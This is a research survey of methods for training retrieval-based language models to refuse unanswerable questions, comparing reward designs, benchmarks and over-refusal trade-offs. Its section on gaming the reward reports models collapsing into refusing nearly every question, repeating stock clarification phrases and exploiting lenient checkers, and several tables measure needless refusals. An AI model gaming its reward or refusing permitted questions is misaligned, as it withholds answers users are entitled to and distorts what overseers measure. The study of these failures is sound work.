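*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to train a model on the documents-only standard. The model first determines whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, it quotes the supporting sentences and answers. If not, it reports that they are insufficient and may then offer an answer from memory with a warning. A refusal in GRACE can therefore still include an answer known to be unreliable, clearly separated from answers that the documents support.

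The training questions come from HotpotQA or from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. In both, people have marked the passages and sentences that support each answer. Zhao and colleagues retrieve five passages per question in five ways: keyword search, embedding search, embedding search followed by reranking, a random draw, and an "oracle" that supplies the marked passages.

For each search method, they randomly make half of the questions answerable and half unanswerable. If the search results for an answerable question lack its marked passage, they replace the lowest-ranked result with that passage. For an unanswerable question, they replace any marked passage with one that does not support the answer. Mixing search methods produces both easy and hard negatives, although some unmarked passages may still contain the answer.

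The reward depends on how far a response gets:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly says the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly says the evidence is sufficient | 1.5 + content score |

The content score measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference text. It uses ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score gives no extra credit for answers from memory.

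These rewards slightly favor answering. If the expected content score is q, saying that the evidence is sufficient earns a higher expected reward whenever the probability that it is sufficient is above 1/(2 + q). For a content score of 1, the threshold is one third. A wrong answer also loses little reward if the model has correctly judged the evidence, since the response still earns at least 1.5.

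The training algorithm is a modified form of DAPO, which is related to GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses and the algorithm calculates their advantages as above. It limits how much one update can change each token's probability, with a looser limit on increases (28%) than on decreases (20%), so that good but unlikely responses can become more likely. Like DAPO, it does not penalize drift from the original model.

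Zhao and colleagues left out the part of DAPO that replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward. They argue that GRACE's rewards vary continuously, so every group contains differences to learn from. This does not always hold for unanswerable questions. If all eight responses correctly report insufficient evidence, each earns exactly 1.5 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

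### What GRACE gained

The table compares training methods for Qwen3 4B with three retrieved passages per question. A judging model assessed the answers. All the methods except GRACE had three examples in the prompt, including one refusal.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct answers (of 296) | HotpotQA: correct refusals (of 204) | QASPER: correct answers (of 1,200) | QASPER: correct refusals (of 251) |
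|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| SFT on GRACE's data | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| DPO on Trust-Align's data | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

ARENA, an RL method whose reward does not account for missing evidence, made the model refuse less often than before. Training on Trust-Align's data made it refuse more often, especially on HotpotQA. GRACE avoided both too few and too many refusals.

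The trained model improved modestly on HotpotQA, with 6 more correct answers and 11 more correct refusals than the untrained model. On QASPER, it made 82 more correct refusals but gave 55 fewer correct answers. Zhao and colleagues highlight a rise in exact matches on HotpotQA from 17.6% to 65.2%. Most of that rise comes from changes in wording rather than gains in knowledge, because the judging model had already accepted 89.5% of the untrained model's answers.

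The results also depend on the model. On HotpotQA, GRACE raised the correct answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which had been overcautious, from 27.4% to 88.9%. But it also lowered the model's correct refusals from 89.2% to 44.6%, so the model then answered more than half of the unanswerable questions.

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of GRACE at a time and tested Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA again:

- **Simpler passages.** Training with only marked passages for answerable questions and random unsupportive ones for the rest lowered correct refusals from 66.2% to 59.8%.
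- **One search method.** Using only embedding search lowered them to 62.3%.
- **No balancing.** Leaving the retrieved passages unchanged raised overall accuracy slightly, from 81.2% to 82.0%, when the test used a search method from training. With an unfamiliar embedding model, accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 83.6% for full GRACE.
- **Exact-match reward.** Giving no partial credit lowered the overlap between quoted and marked evidence from 70.4% to 21.8%, although correct refusals fell only to 62.8%.

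The differences of a few points are uncertain, because the test has 500 questions and the researchers ran each version only once.

GRACE needed 2,000 annotated HotpotQA questions and about 32 hours of GPU time. Zhao and colleagues say its annotation cost was 10% of that of earlier methods. Trust-Align, for example, used 19,000 pairs. However, programs and language models produced Trust-Align's labels, while GRACE needs the exact supporting sentences marked for every question. HotpotQA and QASPER already include these annotations, but a bank or hospital would have to add them to its own data.

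### Reward shaping in health questions

In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) reward the model's reasoning as well as its decision. Reward shaping means adding such intermediate rewards to guide training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on BeerQA, a set of general questions that often need several documents to answer, and tested it on four datasets, including the biomedical datasets BioASQ and PubMedQA.

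Each training question appears with its supporting documents, with those documents plus distractors from a keyword search, or with distractors alone. In the last case, the correct response is a fixed refusal code. The reward adds four parts, along with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

- **Correctness.** A correct answer or refusal earns a bonus, and any other response receives an equal penalty. The amount rises from 3 to 7 during training, so the model can explore more freely at first.
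- **Relevance.** A ranking model scores how relevant the written reasoning is to the question, then subtracts the score of the most relevant document. The result is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant than every single document, which encourages the model to combine them.
- **Format.** A response earns 1 for following the template and loses 1 for breaking it.
- **General quality.** Another model scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness.

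The table shows results on the two biomedical sets. The figures for correct refusals come from tests with only distractors, and the other columns come from tests with both supporting documents and distractors.

| Dataset and training | Correct refusals | Correct answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, none | 48.3% | 32.3% | 11.6% |
| BioASQ, no relevance reward | 83.4% | 48.3% | 30.1% |
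| BioASQ, all rewards | 69.9% | 61.1% | 15.5% |
| PubMedQA, none | 72.3% | 36.6% | 29.2% |
| PubMedQA, no relevance reward | 97.5% | 48.9% | 36.8% |
| PubMedQA, all rewards | 96.2% | 50.7% | 27.8% |

Without the relevance reward, the model refused more often in every case, whether or not it should have. The relevance reward may reduce refusals because a bare refusal contains little reasoning for the ranking model to score. On BioASQ, adding this reward lowered correct refusals by 13.5 points and raised correct answers by 12.8 points. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better formatting, because an answer counted as correct only if it appeared in the required place and matched the reference.

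The benefit is less clear in other tests. When PubMedQA questions came with only their supporting documents, training raised needless refusals from 10.8% to 31.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, the fully trained model needlessly refused 85.6% of questions with distractors, up from 17.2%. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept losing some answers for the sake of caution in high-stakes fields, but a system that refuses this often would be of little use for such questions.

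### Abstain-R1: naming what is missing

A useful refusal tells the user what information would make an answer possible. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. One of their examples is a request for x² + y with a condition that determines x but not y. The model should refuse and point out that y is undefined. Asking for the value of x would be an incorrect clarification.

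Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages, so its results are only indirect evidence about RAG. Training began with SFT on about 4,600 examples, some of which included a text to read, and continued with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. During GRPO, a correctly formatted response earned 1 point, plus the reward in the table.

| Question | Response | Reward |
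|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | Refusal | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Refusal with the correct clarification | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Refusal without it | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The model receives a lower reward for refusing an answerable question than for answering it incorrectly. It therefore learns to notice missing information, but not to refuse a complete problem that is too hard for it.

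To check a clarification, Liang and colleagues use a second model, also with 3 billion parameters. They give it a question asking for the main reason the problem is unanswerable, Abstain-R1's clarification as the response to grade, and a reference clarification as the correct answer. For the final tests, they use a stronger OpenAI model, o4-mini, which agreed with human reviewers on 86 of 100 clarifications.

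The next table shows results on their test of about 2,900 questions from several fields. The last column counts only refusals that also identify what is missing.

| Model | Correct answers | Needless refusals | Correct refusals | With correct clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, no training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
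| Qwen2.5 3B after SFT | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 refused correctly more often than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but answered far fewer questions correctly. Most of its improvement in refusal didn't require RL, since adding five examples to the prompt raised the original model's correct refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Applying RL after SFT raised the correct refusal rate by 16.2 points and slightly increased both correct answers and needless refusals.

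SFT was also the main source of the clarifications. Without it, the model trained with RL still correctly refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, but gave a correct clarification for only 8.5%. Removing the clarification reward had a smaller effect, lowering the share of questions with a correct clarification from 55.1% to 50.2%.

In reading comprehension, the part of the test closest to RAG, correct refusals rose from 2.5% to 76.0% and needless refusals from 23.5% to 29.0%. On world-knowledge questions, needless refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and correct answers fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. The higher overall accuracy came largely from mathematics, the subject of the RL training.

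### How a model can game the reward

RL makes high-reward responses more likely, including those that exploit a flaw in the scoring. The simplest exploit is to refuse everything. In GRACE, this would earn an average of 1 point, because half of the training questions are unanswerable. Always claiming that the evidence is sufficient would earn 1 point plus half the average content score, so refusing everything isn't the best shortcut. Abstain-R1 relies on a penalty for needless refusals to discourage the model from refusing too often. Without the penalty, correct refusals rose to 82.4%, but needless refusals reached 36.2% and correct answers fell to 46.1%.

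A model can learn to refuse almost every question even if the reward makes answering the better choice. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, which can search repeatedly before it answers. A correct answer earned 1, an error 0 and a refusal 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct was above 5%. Yet the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. With no reward for refusing, it learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly. Searching takes many steps to learn, while a refusal earns its small reward immediately, so the agent settled on refusing before it became good at searching.

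SFT on 5,000 example searches prevented the collapse. Zhang, Fan and colleagues then set a separate refusal reward for each question, based on how often the model had answered it correctly before this training:

refusal reward = 1 − (share correct)^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the model to answer. With γ at 0.2, the refusal reward is 0.45 for a question the model got right 5% of the time and 0.02 for one it got right 90% of the time. The reward for refusing also falls if refusals are more common than expected in a batch of training responses. A model trained this way answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% wrongly, compared with 48.8% and 27.3% for a model trained with a fixed refusal reward of 0.2.

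*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Most of the groups that trained the model on refusal contained only errors and refusals, so refusals in those groups always scored above average. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards without a collapse, perhaps because the model could answer many of the questions correctly from their web pages.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a refusal the same reward as a correct answer, so a model could earn the maximum reward by refusing every question. Their model still answered some questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one factual test. They explain that keeping correct answers and replacing doubtful ones with refusals earns a high reward with the least change to the model's behavior.

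A model rewarded for clarifications could also learn to repeat a stock phrase, such as "the question lacks information". Abstain-R1's checker is meant to reject anything that doesn't match the specific reference, which limits a stock phrase to 0.3 points. On a sample of 174 clarifications of mathematics problems, it accepted only 2 of the 21 that o4-mini rejected, but it also rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted, so many good clarifications earned no more than a stock phrase would.

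The checker was less strict on the broader test, where it accepted 62 of the 179 clarifications that o4-mini rejected. Using it to train a model on other subjects would therefore risk rewarding more bad clarifications.

Checker errors can also cause over-refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model gave almost no correct answers, made errors on 3.6% of questions and refused the rest. A rule that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording makes answering look riskier than it is. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time but the rule accepts only half of its correct answers, its apparent accuracy is 40%. With a penalty of 1 for errors, refusing then earns more than answering.

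GRACE scores text by word overlap, so it needs no judging model during training, but it can undervalue a correct answer that uses different words. Rajapakse and de Rijke's relevance reward could reward false reasoning, because the ranking model measures only whether the reasoning is relevant. They combine this reward with rewards for correctness and format, and acknowledge that the ranking model's mistakes could teach unwanted behavior. They did not evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

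## What fine-tuned refusal costs in lost answers

Most of the models described so far that learned to refuse more unanswerable questions also refused more answerable ones. Training may have made such a model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, or it may only have made the model more likely to refuse, which a stricter prompt could also have done. The correct refusal rate rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them by itself.

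### The trade-off curve

Suppose the bank chatbot gives each question a score for how likely the answer is to be missing, and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct refusals and more needless ones. Plotting the correct refusal rate against the over-refusal rate for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. The curve runs from 0% on both rates, where the chatbot refuses nothing, to 100% on both, where it refuses everything. If the scores contain no information about answerability, the two rates are always equal. The better the scores separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, the higher the curve rises between its ends.

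Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the decisions of language models, describes a system's position with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calculates both from the two refusal rates:

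d′ = z(correct refusal rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct refusal rate) + z(over-refusal rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the system leans towards answering. The table shows the rates of correct refusal that follow from three levels of sensitivity.

| Over-refusal rate | Correct refusals, d′ = 0 | Correct refusals, d′ = 1.5 | Correct refusals, d′ = 2.5 |
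|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 44% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 74% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% | 99% |

At a sensitivity of 1.5, lowering a model's threshold can raise correct refusals from 44% to 93%, but the model then refuses half of the answerable questions. Raising its sensitivity to 2.5 instead would increase correct refusals from 44% to 80% without increasing refusals of answerable questions.

*AgentAbstain* tests whether AI agents decline tasks they should not carry out. From one DeepSeek model to the next, sensitivity hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was mainly readier to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, but needlessly declined only about 9% of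 the others, compared with 21%. Ranking the two models by correct refusals alone would put GPT-5.4 first, even though GPT-5.5 was better at telling which tasks to decline.

Calculating d′ from a single pair of rates assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, so the values of d′ below are rough estimates.

### Adding helpful and unhelpful passages

Zhou and colleagues (AAAI 2026) controlled how many of a generator's passages contained the answer. They gave the generator no passages, ten unhelpful passages, one helpful passage among ten or among twenty, or five helpful and five unhelpful passages. The unhelpful passages came from a combined keyword and vector search with reranking, so many of them were probably hard negatives.

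The researchers then compared R-Tuning, which assigns refusals to questions the model can't answer from memory, with in-context fine-tuning. This is SFT with passages in the training prompts, and they tried four versions:

- **Unhelpful passages only.** The target is the correct answer if the model knows it from memory, and "I don't know" otherwise.
- **Helpful passages only.** The target is always the correct answer.
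- **Both kinds in each prompt.** The target is again always the correct answer.
- **Mixture.** The training data combine the examples that have only unhelpful passages with those that have both kinds.

The next table shows how Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B responded when given ten unhelpful passages. The counts were calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 of which the model could answer from memory.

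| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct refusals | Needless refusals | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 159 | 55 | 54 | 35.5% |
| R-Tuning | 25 | 60 | 112 | 103 | 67.8% |
| In-context, unhelpful only | 100 | 73 | 86 | 41 | 27.0% |
| In-context, helpful only | 120 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| In-context, both kinds | 129 | 171 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| In-context, mixture | 123 | 159 | 15 | 3 | 2.0% |

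Without any passages, the untrained model gave 120 correct answers, 88 more than with ten unhelpful passages. It also refused questions at almost the same rate whether it could answer them from its own knowledge (36%) or not (37%), a sensitivity close to zero.

R-Tuning raised these rates to 76% and 68%, mostly by making the model refuse more often overall, with little improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart (d′ is about 0.2). In-context fine-tuning on unhelpful passages produced rates of 58% and 27% (d′ is about 0.8). That model was better at recognizing which questions it could answer from memory when the passages were useless.

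R-Tuning made 49 more needless refusals than the untrained model but gave only 7 fewer correct answers, because the untrained model, when given the passages, got many questions wrong that it could answer without them. R-Tuning's main weakness was that it did nothing to recover those answers, whereas in-context fine-tuning recovered 68 of them.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that R-Tuning improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but this benefit didn't carry over well to prompts full of unhelpful passages. Zhou and colleagues found that the R-Tuned model was about as confident in its needless refusals as in its correct ones. The model fine-tuned on unhelpful passages distinguished the two better.

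The ranking reverses when one of the ten passages is helpful:

| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Published overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 259 | 41 | 0 | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 238 | 41 | 21 | 83.0% |
| In-context, unhelpful only | 193 | 38 | 69 | 78.7% |
| In-context, helpful only | 248 | 52 | 0 | 82.7% |
| In-context, both kinds | 246 | 54 | 0 | 82.0% |
| In-context, mixture | 248 | 52 | 0 | 82.7% |

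The untrained model was the most accurate. The model trained on unhelpful passages gave 66 fewer correct answers and only 3 fewer wrong ones. Even its published accuracy of 78.7% depends on lenient scoring. Zhou and colleagues label questions by what the model remembers and ignore the passages, so they accept 43 of its 69 refusals as correct. Every refused question came with a passage that answered it, so all 69 refusals are over-refusals under both standards of answerability.

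The training data explain this failure. Every example with a refusal as its target used a question the model couldn't answer from memory, and no example showed it finding an unfamiliar answer in a passage. It learned to rely on its memory and make less use of the text. The mixture adds examples in which a helpful passage supplies the answer, and the model trained on it lost only 11 correct answers compared with the untrained model. But it refused only 18 questions when given ten unhelpful passages, so it had also lost most of the trained refusal.

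### Comparing confidence with and without passages

Zhou and colleagues then tried moving part of the decision outside the generator. They estimated confidence by sampling 16 responses and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. They checked these estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25.

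On the Chinese test set, the untrained Qwen model scored 0.078 with one helpful passage among ten, 0.250 without passages and 0.261 with ten unhelpful ones. Its confidence was therefore informative when the answer was in the prompt, but close to useless when the answer was missing, where confidence matters most.

The usual method refuses whenever confidence falls below a threshold. With ten unhelpful passages, this rejects many questions that the model could have answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with two stages:

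1. The system measures the model's confidence with and without the passages. The two levels, and the change between them, indicate whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages help. The system uses this to decide whether to answer with the passages or from memory.
2. It refuses if confidence in the chosen answer is still low.

The table gives the results with ten unhelpful passages. Overall accuracy counts correct answers and correct refusals.

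| Model | Single threshold: accuracy | Single threshold: over-refusal | Two stages: accuracy | Two stages: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.7% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| In-context, unhelpful only | 67.3% | 46.2% | 72.9% | 17.6% |
| In-context, helpful only | 68.3% | 24.3% | 69.7% | 10.6% |

The model trained on unhelpful passages had scored 62.0%, with an over-refusal rate of 27.0%, when it decided on its own. The two-stage method improved both figures, so it did more than change how readily the system refused. It worked nearly as well for the model trained on helpful passages, which never refused by itself. A developer could thus train the generator only to answer and leave refusal to a separate rule. (The untrained model's figures deserve some caution, because its published F1 score for answering, 0.24, is too low to fit the other two-stage results.)

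The method takes a lot of computation, since one question needs 32 responses at 16 samples per estimate. These results also cover only the case with no helpful passage, where falling back on memory is always the right choice. A bank that requires every answer to come from its documents couldn't use that fallback. In the published abstract, Zhou and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for retrieval systems an open problem.

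### Questions from later pages of a wiki

Zhou and colleagues chose the passages themselves. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues instead let an ordinary search run into a real gap in an older copy of the *Minecraft* wiki. The missing facts are in 170 newer pages, which the wiki's contributors created between 2 April 2025 and 6 September 2026. The test has 700 answerable questions from the older pages and 300 unanswerable ones from the newer pages, and a language model writes both kinds in the same way:

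1. The model reads three random chunks from the older wiki and writes a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains.
2. A program finds chunks related to the scenario, in the older pages for an answerable question and in the newer pages for an unanswerable one, and picks one of the five best at random.
3. The model picks out a fact from that chunk. For an unanswerable question, the fact must be missing from the three most similar chunks of the older wiki.
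4. It writes a question whose answer is that fact, and the program adds the question to the scenario.
5. A different model, Gemma 4 31B, searches the older wiki and rejects the question if its label is wrong.

The researchers also read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones, including one about a creeper wielding a diamond sword. A simple classifier given only the questions' phrasing, with item names removed, could barely tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, ranking a random pair correctly 57% of the time.

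The scenarios make refusal harder because they lead the search to familiar subjects. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage the model had used to write the scenario. Removing the scenarios raised the average correct refusal rate of ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

The test counts a response as a correct refusal if it admits that the information is missing, but not if it denies that the item exists, which is scored separately. The distinction changes the rankings. With a single search, Cohere's Command A correctly refused 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while models in the Qwen3.5 family averaged 35.1%. If denials also counted, the two would be almost level, at 72.0% and 73.9%. A language model assigns the labels, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled responses.

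### How the fine-tuned models did

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to refuse. Two were trained on Trust-Align's preference pairs, and the third, Abstain-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning. The table compares each model with the one it came from, after a single search. Accuracy is measured over all answerable questions, with no credit for refusals. The sensitivities are calculated from the refusal rates, and the attempt rates of the first and third models from their published accuracies.

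| Model | Correct refusals | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 97.6% | 49.1% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

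Trust-Align raised correct refusals to about 89% at both model sizes but cut correct answers by more than half. The 3B model refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions, and the refused questions weren't unusually hard. The other 40 model configurations in the study averaged 65.7% accuracy on them, compared with 68.5% on all the answerable questions.

Training also seems to have made some of the remaining answers worse. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the 305 questions it attempted, and the published figures imply that the original model scored about 56.7% on the same questions. For the 7B pair, the same calculation gives 57.4% for Trust-Align and about 65.3% for the original. Thakur and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as their originals when they attempt an answer, but they compare Trust-Align 3B's 52.2% with the 50.3% that the original scored on a larger and somewhat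 harder set of questions.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for refusal moves models along the trade-off frontier rather than beyond it. The frontier is the highest correct refusal rate that any of the 40 other configurations reached while attempting at least a given share of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's correct refusal rate while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions.

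This kind of frontier compares different systems, many of them much larger, so a small model could improve a great deal without passing it. Comparing a model with itself before training shows whether training made it better at recognizing unanswerable questions. Trust-Align's sensitivity fell at both sizes. Abstain-R1's rose from 1.4 to 1.8 when both versions used the same prompt, because training added 12 points of correct refusals and lost only 2.8 points of attempts. The prompt had a larger effect than training, raising the untrained model's correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowering its attempts from about 98% to 75.9%.

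A strict prompt can increase refusals in other models just as much. In a smaller experiment, Thakur and colleagues told nine configurations to answer only from the single passage supplied. The configurations refused 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When they could use their own knowledge, they refused only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. Part of this increase was reasonable, because only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were based on.

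Trust-Align's developers could fairly object to the test because they trained their models to answer only from documents, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's memory and penalizes the model for withholding them. Abstain-R1's refusal training included no retrieved passages. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures how well the methods carry over to a new setting, not how well they do their intended task.

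The difference in standards can explain only some of the lost answers, though. The search missed the target passage for about 63 of the 700 answerable questions. Even if Trust-Align 3B refused all 63, its other 332 needless refusals came when the target passage was in the prompt. A documents-only grader would also count most of those as wrong. The unfamiliar prompt and the game scenarios may account for more of the loss than the difference in standards does.

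Gemma 4 31B, a stronger general-purpose model, did better than any of the three. With thinking switched off, it correctly refused 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, a sensitivity of about 2.7. Its score may be slightly inflated, because the same model had checked the questions during construction.

### Size, thinking and repeated search

Larger models weren't reliably better at refusing unanswerable questions, so waiting for better models may not replace training for refusal, despite Gemma's result. Across 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that every larger model was more accurate. The correlation between size and correct refusals was −0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Release date showed no clear relationship with correct refusals either. The newer Qwen3.5 models, for instance,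 were among the most accurate in the study but also among the most likely to deny that an unfamiliar item existed.

Thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it responds, made models worse at refusing when they had no passages. Of the 13 models that can switch it on and off, 8 gave significantly fewer correct refusals with it on, and none gave significantly more. The average rate of correct refusal fell by 14 points. Many of the lost refusals became denials. Across the 13 models, 372 responses changed from refusal to denial and 51 changed from denial to refusal. Thinking mostly changed how the models declined, since the overall drop would disappear if denials counted as correct.

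With one search, thinking raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 3.4 points on average and lowered the correct refusal rate by only 0.9. However, the correct refusal rate rose by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by an average of 11.6 for the other seven, so a developer has to test the particular model.

Repeated search is a worse trade-off. Allowing up to two more searches raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 68.5% to 69.3%, but led to the 10-point drop in correct refusals. One question was about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the wiki's cut-off date. GPT-OSS 120B correctly refused to answer after one search. After searching again, it found the page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and listed three sizes.

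Some of the decline may come from the extra text alone. In the 11 models that Thakur and colleagues also tested with a larger single search, the correct refusal rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated search. Repeated search also changes the search terms and has the model judge its own evidence, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) found the same tendency outside *Minecraft*. Its questions need several steps of reasoning, and giving the models a search tool undid correct refusals more often than it corrected failures. GLM-5.1 declined for the right reason in only 13.8% of cases, but it identified the right reason in 123 of the 125 cases where it declined. It could evidently recognize that some questions were unanswerable, but it seldom stopped searching and said so.

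### Correct answers that become wrong ones

Fine-tuning a model to refuse can also lower the quality of the answers that remain, as it did with Trust-Align. Trade-off curves leave this out because they are based on the assumption that a lost answer becomes a refusal. The effect is clearer in an experiment by Joren and colleagues with Mistral 7B. On MuSiQue, the version trained to refuse when the context was insufficient gave 8.4 points fewer correct answers than the version trained only on answers, but only 2.2 points more refusals. Even if every additional refusal replaced a correct answer, at least another 6.2 points of correct answers became wrong ones.

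The introduction to their paper says that fine-tuning can raise the refusal rate at the cost of correct answers. This is true only in comparison with the model trained on answers alone. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, the results on HotpotQA are worse in every respect:

| Mistral 7B on HotpotQA | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
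| All targets are answers | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient context only | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

This experiment was small, and Joren and colleagues say the training was uneven, with different saved versions of the model giving very different results. The experiment shows that refusal training can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

One way to avoid this damage is to train the model only to answer accurately and leave refusal to a separate confidence score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. Several kinds of score became much worse at separating Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from its errors, but a classifier that read the model's internal states stayed fairly reliable when the researchers retrained it after each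 change to the model. In some cases, accuracy rose enough to improve the whole system despite the weaker scores.

Joren and colleagues also got better results without changing the generator, which avoids the risk of damaging it. They combined the generator's stated confidence with a second model's judgment of whether the context was sufficient. At about 70% coverage on HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were over 5 percentage points more accurate with this method than with confidence alone.

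Fine-tuning can nevertheless improve a model's decisions about when to refuse. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained models on written reasoning about conflicting evidence and tested them on a benchmark in which 82.6% of the questions were answerable. A model that always answered would make the right choice 82.6% of the time, and one that refused at random would do worse. None of the untrained configurations beat 82.6% by more than the margin of error. All the trained ones made the right choice between 92.7% and 97.6% of the time. Refusing more often could not have produced this gain unless the models had also become better at choosing which questions to refuse.

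## When the answer depends on several sources

L2R, the system with a curated knowledge base, lets a question through its gate if a single stored entry is close enough. Cao's demonstration base included the entry "DeepMind was founded in 2010". Suppose this is the only entry and a user asks, "Was DeepMind founded before OpenAI?" The entry shares a subject and a relation with the question, so its distance might be 0.5. With a confidence of 1, it passes the threshold of 0.75, although the base contains nothing about OpenAI. Only the generator can then refuse. If it learned in training that OpenAI started in 2015, it may answer "yes", which is true but has no support in the base.

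An answer can depend on several sources in four ways:

- **Joined facts.** The answer follows only from two or more facts together, as in the DeepMind question.
- **Disagreement.** The sources give different answers.
- **Partial coverage.** The question has several parts, and the sources answer only some of them.
- **Unequal collections.** The system searches collections that differ in their relevance scores, in how far people trust them or in who may read them.

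### Why a missing fact is easy to overlook

Suppose a knowledge base contains each fact that users need with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It can answer 80% of questions that need one fact, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of those that need two, and 51% of those that need three. A gate that looks for one close entry opens more often as questions need more facts, because it stays closed only if every needed fact is missing. The table is based on the assumption that any needed fact is close enough to open the gate and that nothing else is.

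| Facts needed | Base can answer | Gate opens | Gate opens but a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 32% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% | 48% |

Treating the two facts as independent is a simplification, because one page about AI companies might give both founding dates. The knowledge base could answer 80% of two-fact questions if both facts were always present or absent together, but only 60% if their gaps overlapped as little as possible.

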